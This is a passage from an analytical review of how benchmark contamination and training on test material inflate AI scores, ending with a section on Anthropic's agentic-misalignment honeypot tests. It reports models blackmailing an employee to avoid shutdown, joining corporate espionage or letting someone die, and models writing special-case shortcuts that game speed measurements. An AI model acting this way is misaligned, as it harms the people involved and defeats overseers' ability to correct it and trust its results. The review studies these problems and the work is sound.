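| Training on the test task | 7.1 ± 3.5 | 16.8 ± 6.3 |
| Everything else | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 6.3 |

On GSM8K, other improvements could therefore have added as much as 6 points without showing up clearly.

This analysis assumes that training on the test task eventually stops raising scores. Suppose a newer model has already seen 50,000 practice questions and an older one has seen none. After both train on another 100,000, the newer model is still 50,000 ahead, so *T* is effectively equal only if those extra questions no longer help. If they still helped, the newer models should have kept some of their lead, and they didn't, which gives the assumption some support. But the scores would also be equal if the practice taught older models a real skill that newer ones had gained in other ways, and the GSM8K results can't rule that out.

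The comparison also holds training computation constant, so it misses some kinds of progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which was trained with a similar amount of computation. The regression shows no progress between them, but the newer model has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

### Why this isn't the effect of releasing a benchmark

MMLU came out in September 2020 and GSM8K in October 2021. None of the study's 56 models is older than MMLU, and only one, GPT-J, is older than GSM8K. Both benchmarks had been out for at least two years by the November 2023 split, so their release doesn't distinguish the two groups of models.

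The two groups of models differ in a set of training practices that spread in late 2023, and many things could have encouraged those practices. Public leaderboards were ranking open models by MMLU and GSM8K scores, but developers who only wanted a better assistant also had reasons to add questions and answers to pretraining. Without MMLU, developers might still have trained models on multiple-choice questions to prepare for ARC-Challenge or some other test. The study explains a gap between the two groups but doesn't establish what those models would have been like if nobody had released MMLU.

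Another comparison in the same study suggests that the November 2023 date was not essential. At equal computation, models trained on both English and Chinese led mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, although several of the bilingual families came out before that date. Equal practice removed this gap too. Some developers had apparently started such practice earlier than others, which is a difference in adoption rather than in exposure to a release.

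Newer models also led on five harder benchmarks that a public leaderboard adopted in June 2024, when the last of the 56 models came out. One was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU so new that the leaderboard's makers considered it free of contamination. Newer models led there by 13.7% of the gap between the best and worst models, close to their 15.3% lead on MMLU. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they led by 14.5%. After the researchers trained all the models equally on the same multiple-choice material, the lead on GPQA disappeared, but the lead on MMLU-Pro shrank by only 19% and remained statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer options, while the training questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead was no longer significant.

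Developers can raise their models' scores on a benchmark before they have heard of it, by training for others in a similar format. Using MMLU-Pro as an untargeted control for MMLU would therefore have subtracted most of the effect of targeting from the estimate.

### The same adjustment on reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to models that developers fine-tune for mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 points in the scores that developers had reported. Wang and Heckel trained the original and the fine-tuned versions in the same two steps. They first used reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. They then used it on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding each model whenever its answer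 agreed with the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the gap nearly disappeared.

The researchers trained the models on half of the test questions, without the answers, and the models scored almost the same on that half as on the other. This suggests that seeing the specific questions in training gave them little advantage.

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning models trained on that stronger model's output, kept a consistent advantage after equal preparation. Equal preparation therefore doesn't remove every difference between models, which is also somewhat reassuring for Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method. The same caution applies as with GSM8K, though. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the result may mean that reasoning gains are easy to reproduce rather than that they aren't real.

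Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the original adjustment. They fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The choice of dataset may have mattered less in the original study, which used hundreds of times more mathematics problems. Even so, researchers who adjust for practice should try more than one source of practice material.

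### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, approached the problem from the other side. They wanted to compare models that had taken different tests, so they put models and benchmarks on one scale. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where *C_m* is the model's capability (not computation, as in the earlier equations), *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope *α_b* determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

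The researchers fitted this statistical model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4.5 had a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 4, GPT-4.5 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 90%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

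Models that score better on one benchmark tend to score better on others, as on Zhu's leaderboard, although a single number can't describe everything a model does well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories.

### Nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones

If developers train for particular benchmarks, models should look more capable on those than on others. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left nine reported ones, which by the paper's lists must have been Aider Polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, OSWorld, OTIS Mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and VideoMME. They compared these with the ten unreported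 benchmarks that had the most models tested.

The paper estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. To put the two estimates on the same scale, it added one benchmark to both groups, then repeated the calculation with each benchmark as the shared one. On average, models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. The paper equates this with a sixth of a year of progress, but at its own rate of 0.55 units a year it would be more than a fifth, so the figure in units is the better one to use.

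The number of points that 0.12 units adds depends on the benchmark's slope. For a model that would otherwise score 50%, it adds about 3 points if the slope is 1 and about 12 if the slope is 4.

To see whether such a gap could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report scores selectively.

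### How the test could miss a real effect

The sample for this test is 19 benchmarks, regardless of how many models were tested on them. As a rough guide, if we treat the average p-value as two-sided and assume a normal distribution, the standard error is about 0.10 units and the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.31. The upper end is equivalent to nearly seven months of progress. The true gap would have to be about 0.27 units, or half a year of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Repeating the calculation with different anchors doesn't add much evidence, because it reuses the same benchmarks.

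There is a deeper problem in the equation itself. Suppose that training for a benchmark helps every model as much as 0.3 extra units of capability would. The predicted score then depends on

(C_m + 0.3) − D_b = C_m − (D_b − 0.3)

so the model can fit the higher scores equally well by making the benchmark 0.3 units easier and leaving every capability unchanged. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the difficulty of only one benchmark. The test can detect targeting mainly when it helps some models more than others, and the adjustable slopes can hide part of that as well. If all the large developers trained equally hard for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark would simply look easy.

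The classification is also crude, because it counts a benchmark as targeted by every developer if any one of them reported it. Most benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements, so the average gap probably includes many models whose developers never trained for the benchmark. Some reported benchmarks are hard to target directly, such as FrontierMath, whose questions are mostly secret. Developers may also use unreported benchmarks internally. All of these errors make the two groups more alike than they would be if benchmarks were classified correctly.

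Spillovers push the estimate down further. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning runs increasingly resemble benchmarks. Models trained this way will probably improve even on tests their developer has never reported, and the comparison subtracts that improvement.

The null result is therefore weak evidence that targeting has no effect. It does count against the possibility that, on reported benchmarks alone, some developers' models have an advantage equivalent to a year or more of progress.

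### Open and closed models

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, avoids the problem with difficulty by comparing two groups of developers on the same benchmark. It measured how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to catch up with closed ones. For each benchmark, it set thresholds, usually every 5 points, and counted the months between the first closed model to reach a threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

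Recent open models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The post suggests that developers of open models filter out less benchmark data or train more for the tests. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, and warns that its capabilities index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone method, could understate the gap. On that index, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

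Open models trail closed models by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. This extra lag is a difference-in-differences estimate of how much more public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models than those of closed models. Targeting that helps both groups equally cancels out, so the total effect of targeting could be larger.

The difference may also have other causes. The private benchmarks test different skills, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. To protect their questions, some testers ran open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve slightly degraded versions. Closed developers had advantages on some supposedly private tests, such as OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. Each of these could make open models look further behind on private benchmarks than they are. Many of the public benchmark scores also came from the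 developers. Because the comparison covers only 17 benchmarks, it is suggestive evidence of unequal targeting, and I would not put much weight on the exact number of months.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies measure different parts of the effect of training for tests.

| | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Newer and older models on the same benchmark | The same models on reported and unreported benchmarks |
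| Models | Open base models, 2021–2024 | Open and commercial models, mostly from 2023 on |
| Gains that spread to similar tests | Included | Subtracted |
| Gains that all models share | Missed if older models share them too | Mostly absorbed into the benchmark's difficulty |
| Result | 7 points on MMLU, 19 on GSM8K | 0.12 capability units, not significant |

Suppose that practice with common formats and problem types raised newer models' scores by 10 points on reported benchmarks and by 8 on unreported ones. Comparing newer models with older ones that had no such practice would show the 10-point effect on reported benchmarks, but comparing reported with unreported benchmarks would show a difference of only 2 points, which a test with 19 benchmarks would almost certainly miss. The results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA suggest that spillovers of this size are realistic, at least for multiple-choice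 questions.

The studies also cover different periods and kinds of test, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in the effect of targeting. Picking a letter on a multiple-choice test is a narrow skill that a model can learn with modest practice. Fixing software or operating a computer involves many skills, so practice might raise scores on such tests more slowly. Targeting still matters for them, though, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports sharp drops in scores when testers slightly change familiar coding tasks.

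Epoch AI's data could support a sharper test, which would use the fact that developers report different benchmarks. A researcher could add a term to the equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b) + τR_mb)

Here *R_mb* equals one if the developer of model *m* had already reported benchmark *b* for an earlier model. A benchmark's difficulty is the same for every developer, so it can no longer absorb the whole effect. The coefficient *τ* measures how much better a model does on benchmarks its own developer had already reported.

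A positive *τ* could still mean that developers report tests of what they were already good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which might reflect either targeting or a long-standing focus on coding. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based test that none of the eight developers had reported, so a developer's models can do unusually well on a benchmark that the developer hasn't publicly adopted.

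## How much does training on a benchmark's material raise the score?

Researchers who train models themselves decide which models see the test material, so they don't have to infer exposure from scores. They compare the models that saw it with models that had the same training without it.

### Teaching a model half of the answers

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built such an experiment from questions that no model can answer by skill. Each question shows a unique key, a programming task with one value missing, and four values to choose from. An invented private registry links each key to one of the values. All four values produce a working program, but only the linked one passes every hidden test. A model that hasn't seen the registry can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

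Singh created 2,048 task families, each with one registry entry, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. For each language, Singh trained two adapters for each of two open models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior. One adapter learned the registry entries for half of the families and the other learned the rest, so every family had an exposed and an unexposed adapter. The effect is

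effect = average over families of (score with exposed adapter − score with unexposed adapter)

Both adapters answer the same questions and received the same amount of extra training, so neither easy questions nor the extra training can bias this comparison.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
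| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) |

Exposure clearly raised the scores, but the sizes say little about other benchmarks. Suppose a model recalls a share *p* of the answers, and would get a share *b* of the questions right without having seen them. If it is equally likely to recall easy and hard ones, its score rises by

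gain = p(1 − b)

With *b* at 25%, gains of 3.2 and 10.7 points mean that the models recalled only about 4% and 14% of the answers, although each adapter was trained on every entry 64 times. One likely reason is that Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength. Singh fixed these settings before the final runs, so they don't cast doubt on whether the effect exists, but other settings would presumably have changed its size. The settings also differed between the four rows, so the table can't show which model is more susceptible. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

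The formula also implies that the same leak raises a stronger model's score by less. A model that would score 80% without the leak gains only about 3 points from recalling 14% of the answers.

The effect was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the questions, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh renamed the tables and data fields. But every version kept the same key, and the adapters had learned to connect the key with the answer. This can happen with real benchmarks too. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, one model reproduced a fix from little more than the problem's identifier.

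### How many copies it takes

The score depends heavily on how many copies of the benchmark are in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and could solve almost none of the problems without having trained on them.

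Scores stayed close to those of the uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, then jumped to the maximum at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data.

The models made these gains by reciting memorized solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, models that had seen up to 316 copies scored between 0% and 0.04%. Singh's adapters kept their advantage after rewording because they only had to link a key to one value, whereas a model that recites a long solution probably needs the familiar wording to start. So if a model's score falls sharply on reworded problems, it had probably memorized text, but it may still have learned the answers in another form if its score doesn't fall.

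A model can also absorb test material long before its score rises. Training on a single copy improved how well most of the models predicted the text of the correct solutions. The researchers estimate that these models predicted it better than they would have after unlimited training on clean data, although this estimate extrapolates a fitted curve very far.

The effect of a given number of copies also depends on later training. Training on more fresh text reduced it. Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems helped models that had seen few copies of the test, but it made heavily contaminated ones worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized. Scores also depend on how randomly the models choose words during testing. More randomness cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for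 lightly contaminated ones.

Extrapolating from these models to commercial ones is hard. One hundred copies of the MATH test set would make up only about 0.002% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage. But larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so the position of the jump is approximate even within the experiment.

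### Small changes to familiar tasks

Outside auditors can't control what a company's released models were trained on, so they look for traces of exposure. On October 20, 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. An altered task might require lowercase filenames or start from slightly different code. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. A model that can work out a solution to the original task should also be able to solve the altered version, while one that learned a particular solution may not.

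*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, the margin of error on each drop could be as large as 13 points, though it is probably smaller because the two versions of the tasks are so similar. The 2.5-point difference between the two drops is far too small to show that one model was more exposed than the other.

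The dates allow for exposure to DeepSWE, which came out in May 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled its model on October 23, when a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was already out. Moonshot therefore had about five months before launch in which it could have trained on DeepSWE, but MaxxBench was published only three days before the launch. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. This makes accidental exposure through those projects' public code less likely, but it wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately training on the benchmark.

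The modified tasks may simply be harder. Each added requirement gives a model another way to fail, even one that has never seen the original tasks. Scores can drop a lot on harder tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier version with a deliberately harder one, and the six models it compared on both versions scored 9 to 26 points lower on the new one.

A model finished before May 2026 couldn't have trained on DeepSWE, so testing one would help to show whether the drops come from exposure or from the modified tasks being harder. Suppose such a model scored 30% on the original tasks and 19% on the modified ones. In log-odds, that is about the same drop as DeepSeek's, so difficulty alone could account for the DeepSeek result. If the older model scored 30% on both, exposure would be a much better explanation. Without such a comparison, the drops are only weak evidence of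 exposure.

### Rules that the instructions never mentioned

Checking a model's output for information that skill can't easily provide avoids much of the difficulty problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a version of the command-line benchmark, uses hidden tests to grade the model's work. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't specify any ranges. When auditors asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges.

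Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported this kind of behavior on November 3, 2026. Hidden rules appeared in the output of 23.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts and none of those by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found a smaller gap. K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), compared with 1 of 63 (1.6%) for K3. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly 2% of the time or less. In a second test, the researchers wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to prompt it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then stated apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on 6 of 66.

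K3 is an unusually good comparison model because the newer model has the same base and differs mainly in its later training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the rules had come from web pages in the shared pretraining data, both models could have learned them.

The dates also fit, though less exactly. K3 came out in July 2026. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* lists results for models released as late as July 24, so version 4.0 probably appeared after K3. It existed by late October, when Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on it. So Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on the finished benchmark, but probably not K3. However, version 3.0 was built in public, one task at a time. If version 4.0 was too, some of its tasks were public before the official release.

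K3.1 Pro might also be better than K3 at guessing what a grader will check. Harmony textbooks give the usual range of each voice, so a capable model could work out reasonable limits by itself. The replication used a language model to identify hidden rules, and that model may have counted some sensible guesses. The few cases from K3 suggest that this happens occasionally. Guessing doesn't easily explain why K3.1 Pro followed a rule that its instructions contradicted, so the edited tasks are the strongest evidence. K3 was probably unexposed to version 4.0 but is also weaker, so it would help to test a model about as capable as K3.1 Pro that had certainly not seen that version.

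If Moonshot used these tasks in reinforcement learning, the model could have learned the rules without reading the hidden tests. Attempts that kept the voices within range would have earned higher rewards, and training would have made such attempts more common. A search for copied text in the training data wouldn't find this exposure.

### A base model that recites the test

The clearest signs of training on test items come from base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of them a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test, in order and with the right answers. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it also reproduced the benchmark's typo "examble".

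The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer, along with any answer options.

| Share of test items reproduced | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
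| WinoGrande | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 12.6% |

The other three models are a check on the method, because if a typical language model could invent these questions from a few examples, all four would have done so. This seems to happen with WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence can often write the other, which explains why the four percentages are so similar. This pairing can't explain ERNIE's results on the other three benchmarks.

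It is less clear how much the leaks raised ERNIE's scores. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it fell from first to last among the four models. But a model could have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval. If it would have scored 80% without the leak, the leak added 20 points, but the adjustment removes 96. The 16.6-point drop in the average is therefore best read as the maximum effect of the leaks the researchers detected. Material that ERNIE had learned but didn't recite word for word could have added more.

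HumanEval and GSM8K both came out in 2021, so all four developers had years to collect them, and dates don't help explain the differences between these models. The developers presumably differed in how they gathered and filtered their data. ERNIE wrote out the questions in order, which suggests that its training data contained whole copies of the tests rather than scattered discussions of them. But a developer can acquire a whole test set without meaning to, since the Olmo 3 team found complete ones in other groups' datasets.

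### Speech that the model couldn't hear

Exposure also affects speech-recognition models. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, published in August 2026, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice technology company, studied 11 open models. They looked for cases in which the benchmark's official transcript differs from what a careful listener would write down.

They mainly used VoxPopuli, a benchmark of recordings from the European Parliament. Its transcripts contain many mistakes, such as leaving out "Thank you" before "Mr. President". They also silenced numbers in the recordings and checked whether models switched between "Mr" and "Mister" to match each benchmark's spelling. The highest-scoring models often reproduced the official transcript even where the audio contradicted it or contained only silence. More accurate speech recognition can't explain this,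 because the silenced numbers were no longer in the audio.

About 3% of the words in the VoxPopuli transcripts appear to be affected by errors. A perfectly accurate model would therefore have an error rate of roughly 3%, while a model that reproduced every mistake could get to zero. When the best models are only one or two percentage points apart, reproducing these mistakes could easily change their order.

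For comparison, the researchers collected parliamentary recordings with similar transcription errors from June 2026, after every model's training had ended. They also used a private set of conversations. The models' bias toward the official transcripts persisted in synthetic recordings that imitated the voices of the benchmark's test speakers, but often weakened with new speakers from the same parliament. If the models had only learned how parliamentary transcribers work, the bias should have been about as strong with the new speakers.

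The study also included a small difference-in-differences experiment. The researchers added eight seconds of benchmark audio to the end of a clip that a model had transcribed faithfully, and in a second version they added eight seconds of ordinary conversation. The effect was

share of transcripts that changed after benchmark audio − share that changed after ordinary audio

This removes any effect of making the clip longer. In some cases the benchmark audio made a model drop or alter words it had previously transcribed correctly.

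The models could behave this way without having seen the test transcripts. VoxPopuli has an official training set that developers are free to use, and in one widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. A model could have learned these speakers' voices and the transcribers' habits from the training set alone. The study shows that models behave differently on benchmark audio, but it doesn't establish whether the cause is contamination or training on the test task.

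### Whether the gains carry over to other coding tasks

Training for a benchmark could still be worthwhile if it taught a broader skill. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They compared seven public models with the models they were based on. Other groups had fine-tuned the seven on records of AI agents fixing software problems like those in SWE-bench.

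The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on other tasks from Django, the project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing piece of code from its description, finish a half-written piece, or find and repair a broken one. The researchers also tested them on 341 newer problems from LiveCodeBench. The fine-tuning brought little or no improvement on either set. If it had taught the models to program better in general, it should have helped with other work on Django.

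The researchers then fine-tuned two models on one type of Django task at a time. This didn't generally help with the other types or with LiveCodeBench, so the poor transfer wasn't limited to SWE-bench. But giving older and newer models equal training on multiple-choice questions had removed the newer models' lead on GPQA, even though the training material didn't include GPQA. Transfer may be easier when two tests share a format.

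The study probably understates transfer somewhat. SWE-bench training teaches a model to search through files, run programs and correct itself over many steps, but the Django tests required a single answer without tools. With one attempt at each of the 359 Django test problems, a real improvement of 2 or 3 points would also be hard to distinguish from chance. The models had at most about 32 billion parameters and fairly narrow extra training, while a large company would mix such tasks with many others.

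Poor transfer helps difference-in-differences studies in one way, by making one coding benchmark a better control for another. It also means that a higher SWE-bench score after this kind of training is weak evidence that a model will be more helpful to users with other programming work.

### From publication to exposure

Experiments like Singh's estimate the effect of exposure, but the effect of publication also depends on how much publication changes the chance of exposure. Suppose exposure adds 10 points, and publishing a benchmark raises the probability that a developer trains on its material from 20% to 50%. Publication then adds 3 points on average. The probability without publication is above zero because developers may train on very similar tasks even if nobody publishes the benchmark. For the actual test items, it is close to zero.

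One experiment did vary the disclosure of a test, though with AI models trying to raise the score. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading models repeatedly rewrite small programs for graphics chips. After each round, the procedure kept the new version if it ran faster on a set of measured configurations. At the end, Gallego tested the winner on a configuration held back from the search. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster, 16 failed to show a comparable gain there. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-back one, because the model had written a special shortcut for the measured case without being asked to. Two of the 16 failures did not come from gaming the test, since the held-back configuration was already running near the limit of the hardware.

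In three of the tasks, the instructions had accidentally revealed the held-back configuration. Gallego reran these tasks with and without that information. The models wrote special code for the held-back configuration in four cases when they had the information and in none when they didn't. In this small sample, disclosure therefore changed how the models wrote the programs, but the overall share of programs that passed the final test stayed about the same. Pass rates alone would not have revealed the change.

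A company has more choices than a model in such a loop. It can ignore a new benchmark, filter out its questions, or buy thousands of similar tasks. The audits of Kimi and ERNIE give good reason to think that test material influenced those models, but they can't show whether anyone at Moonshot or Baidu looked for it. That would require the companies' records of the data they acquired.

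## Do safety evaluations change training, and does behavior improve outside the test?

Anthropic has published an account of how it changed its training after one safety evaluation. In 2025 it released a test for "agentic misalignment", in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company then tried in training its Claude models, including the methods that worked poorly.

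### The blackmail test

In one version of the test, the model handles email for a fictional company and is instructed to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown, object to it openly, or threaten to expose the affair. Evaluators call this kind of scenario a honeypot, because it tempts the model to misbehave. Models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail, and in other scenarios they took part in corporate espionage or let someone die.

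Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude misbehaved largely because its safety training had not covered such situations. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. They also considered whether safety training had rewarded the misbehavior by mistake, or whether training on other skills had encouraged it. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehavior, which counts against the idea that training had been encouraging it.

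Claude also misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave it a different name. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which included many science fiction stories about badly behaved AI.

### Training on scenarios like the test

The researchers first tried training the model on similar scenarios. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Sonnet 4's pretraining had ended before the 2025 report came out, so its pretraining data couldn't have included the report's description of the test.

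This training reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15% on average across honeypot tests about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers had expected a larger effect because every training example showed the right conduct in a situation much like the tests.

They got much better results by changing how the AI in the examples explained itself. They generated the examples with added instructions, such as to think about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then removed these instructions before training. In the resulting examples, the AI discussed its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3%. That figure is for the best of eight sets of instructions, so it probably understates misbehavior slightly, but luck is unlikely to explain much of a 12-point difference.

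The researchers also tried training data in which the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. Claude discusses the tradeoffs and says the operators and executives should make the decision. Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

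| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

### Whether the improvement carried over

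The last two rows look equally good, but the two models behaved differently on other tests. In Anthropic's automated audit, one model simulates users and tools to probe another model in many different situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this audit's measures. The model trained on advice had the best result on its overall measure of misaligned behavior.

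Honeypot training therefore made the test less useful. Before the training, a high blackmail rate was a sign of a broader problem. Afterward, the rate was near zero but the broader problem remained. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

The advice data was not fully independent of the test. The researchers generated it starting from a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared versions of the data by their honeypot scores. For example, misbehavior was about 1% with a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution (the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave) and 19% without it. Because the honeypot score helped them choose the data, the audit is better evidence that the improvement carried over. However, they used an older version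 of the audit, and it also consists of simulated situations.

Other training material that looked nothing like the test also helped. Training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the researchers added tool definitions to chat-based safety training, the models improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

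Anthropic trained only two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the honeypots. Starting with Opus 4.5, it applied the broader methods to every production model, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was also close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This pattern fits the experiments, but on its own it would be weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

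### What the evaluation caused

This case provides better evidence of how developers train models than any of the capability benchmarks do. The company says it wrote training scenarios to resemble the test, and it names the models trained on them. The evidence that the new data changed behavior is also good, because the researchers trained the same model on different data and compared the results.

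It is much harder to say what would have happened without the evaluation. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training, and that assessment had already revealed agentic misalignment before Anthropic published a test for it. Anthropic would have had a reason to fix the problem even if it had kept the test private, so the effect of publication on the company could be close to zero.

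Building the test could have had a larger effect than publishing it. Researchers can use a measured misbehavior rate, here 22% across three honeypot tests, to compare datasets, whereas a vague worry about agents is hard to train against. But without this test, the company would probably have used another one from its assessment. Kutasov and colleagues don't try to separate these possibilities, which would require records of what the company planned before it saw the results.

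The case is also of limited use to a funder of outside evaluations, because Anthropic chose the problem, built the test and controlled the training. A company may be much less willing to act on an unwelcome result published by an outside group.

The changes in production models are even harder to attribute. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic also changed its reinforcement learning tasks and rewards and made other improvements to its data. The experiments show that the new data could have lowered the blackmail rate by a lot, but they don't show how much of the actual fall it caused.

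### Other developers as a comparison group

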